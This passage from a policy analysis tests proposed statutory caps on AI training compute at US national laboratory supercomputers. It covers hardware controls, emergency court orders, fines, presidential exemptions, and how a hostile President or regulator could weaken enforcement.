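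The laboratory still controls the scheduler. Scher and Thiergart describe a more tamper-resistant approach, a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, and could then fit it to existing chips. They also like the idea of limiting bandwidth, so that a group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the rest of the cluster. The group could still run a finished model but could not usefully join a large training run. That would suit a data centre used only to answer users' questions, but it would probably ruin a laboratory cluster, because many physics simulations also run on thousands of chips and need fast connections among them.

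### Emergency court orders

The last repair replaces the sixty-day notice:

> A State or an injured person may ask a court to stop an unlicensed run as soon as they have notified the regulator, and need not post a bond. Anyone entitled to sue over a finished run may do so after giving two days' notice.

Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the emergency is serious enough. The order normally lasts up to fourteen days, and the judge can extend it or replace it with a longer injunction after a hearing. The clause needs to mention the bond because court rules normally require whoever requests the order to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, but States and private plaintiffs are not, and a judge might set a large sum for stopping a machine like Lux.

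Emergency orders are the weakest of the three repairs when the cap is low. Tennessee would have to discover an unlicensed run on Lux, find a lawyer and persuade a judge within 39 hours. Emergency orders are much more useful with a cap of 10^26, which even Argonne's planned centre would need thirteen days to reach. A drafter who expects a cap near 10^24 should focus mainly on the automatic stop, while one who expects 10^26 can rely more on the licence and the courts.

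The fine also needs to change, because an agency should not profit from an unauthorized run. The penalty could be three times the market price of every operation above the licensed maximum, with no cap per case. An unlicensed run has a maximum of zero, so the penalty would apply to every operation. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the fine for an unlicensed run of 10^24 operations on Lux would be about $950,000, eight times the fine under EPA's daily rate.

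With these changes the 10^24 cap holds on Lux if the operator counts honestly. Relying on the operator's honesty is a real weakness, but the contractor that keeps the count is itself liable for the fine and cannot pass it on to the Energy Department.

### A classified cluster with a one-year exemption

In the second test, the run moves to El Capitan, the machine at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The President uses the exemption as first written to sign an order releasing the cluster from the Act for one year.

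SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops, or 1.67 × 10^19 operations a second, on a benchmark for AI workloads. This is a measured speed, so it replaces the whole bracket in the formula. It only approximates training speed, because the benchmark solves a large set of equations rather than training a model. At that speed the machine would reach 10^24 operations in 17 hours and 10^26 in 69 days. Over the year of the exemption it could perform about 5.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for five runs at the higher cap or more than five hundred at the lower one.

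The cap does not hold, and Congress might not learn of it for months. If the President signed the order in February, Congress would receive the January report eleven months later.

A narrower exemption would replace the last part of the clause:

> The President may exempt one model from the limit by an order that states a maximum number of operations and lapses after ninety days. The maximum may not exceed ten times the limit unless Congress has approved a higher one by law. The President shall send the order to the regulator and to the committees concerned before the run starts. All other duties continue to apply.

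Under a cap of 10^24, the order could allow at most 10^25 operations, which El Capitan would perform in about a week, so the ninety-day deadline would never matter. Under a cap of 10^26, the order could allow up to 10^27 operations, but El Capitan would perform only 1.3 × 10^26 before the order lapsed. The President would have to sign eight orders in a row to finish the run. Keeping both the compute limit and the deadline is worthwhile because each restricts the run when the other is too loose.

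An exemption would still lift the cap here. The ceiling of ten times the limit can hold, but only the regulator's cleared inspectors could enforce it, because neither California nor a private plaintiff could see the run. The inspectors would have to work outside office hours, since a run that started at six on a Friday evening would reach 10^24 at about half past ten on Saturday morning. The automatic stop therefore matters even more at Livermore than at Oak Ridge. The licence that takes effect after fourteen days of silence should not apply to classified runs, which should wait until an inspector has examined them.

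The inspectors' work will get harder with Mission and Vision, the next two supercomputers at Los Alamos. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) describes their hardware platform as able to handle traditional simulation and newer AI work on the same infrastructure, so an inspector could not treat any part of either machine as reserved for physics.

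### A President who wants the run

In the last case, the President wants the Energy Department to train above the limit and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, can dismiss a regulator who objects.

A single order could defeat the first version of the clause. Exempting Lux for a year would exempt the whole machine, including the time that private customers buy. At 35 percent utilisation, the 1.75 million node-hours reserved for partners and AMD would allow about 8.8 × 10^25 operations, enough for about 88 runs at a cap of 10^24. None of the companies would have to show that its model was related to national security.

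The President may not need the order, because he could tell the regulator not to act against the laboratory. If the regulator had already imposed a fine, the Attorney General could decline to collect it. A drafter cannot remove that freedom and keep the fines, because the Office of Legal Counsel relied on that freedom when it found the fines constitutional.

The repaired clause does better on an unclassified machine. The regulator cannot license a run above the limit, so the President gains nothing there by controlling the regulator. He can exempt one model at a time, with notice to Congress, up to ten times the limit, and he could sign an exemption every week. A cap of 10^24 is therefore effectively 10^25 for the government's own runs.

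Beyond that the President needs Congress, or a laboratory willing to break the law. Suppose he tells Oak Ridge to switch off the automatic stop and keep training. Lux would take sixteen days to reach 10^25, so Tennessee would have time to get an emergency order if it learned of the run early. Illinois would have about 32 hours at Argonne's planned centre. The contractor that runs the laboratory would face a State fine, which the President could not cancel because his pardon power does not cover penalties under State law. Federal fines could follow under a later President. The usual time limit for them is five years, which is longer than one presidential term but shorter than two, so the statute should pause the limit while the President who ordered the run is in office.

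This case exposes a gap in the wording on enforcers. A State may enforce only if the regulator has approved its programme. Under RCRA, EPA can also withdraw approval after a hearing if it finds that the State is running its programme badly. A President who controlled the regulator could have it refuse Tennessee's application or start proceedings to revoke the State's approval. The statute should treat any State that enacts the federal limit word for word as approved, and let only a court withdraw that approval.

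Tennessee also has to be willing to fight, because nobody else is well placed to stop the run. On Lux, then, the effective cap on a hostile President is ten times the stated number, and it holds only if Tennessee is determined to enforce it.

It does not hold at all on El Capitan. The President could reassign the cleared inspectors or order the laboratory to keep them out, and no State could see what the machine was doing. The only inspectors beyond his control would be auditors who answer to Congress, such as those at the Government Accountability Office, and they would need security clearances from the executive branch.
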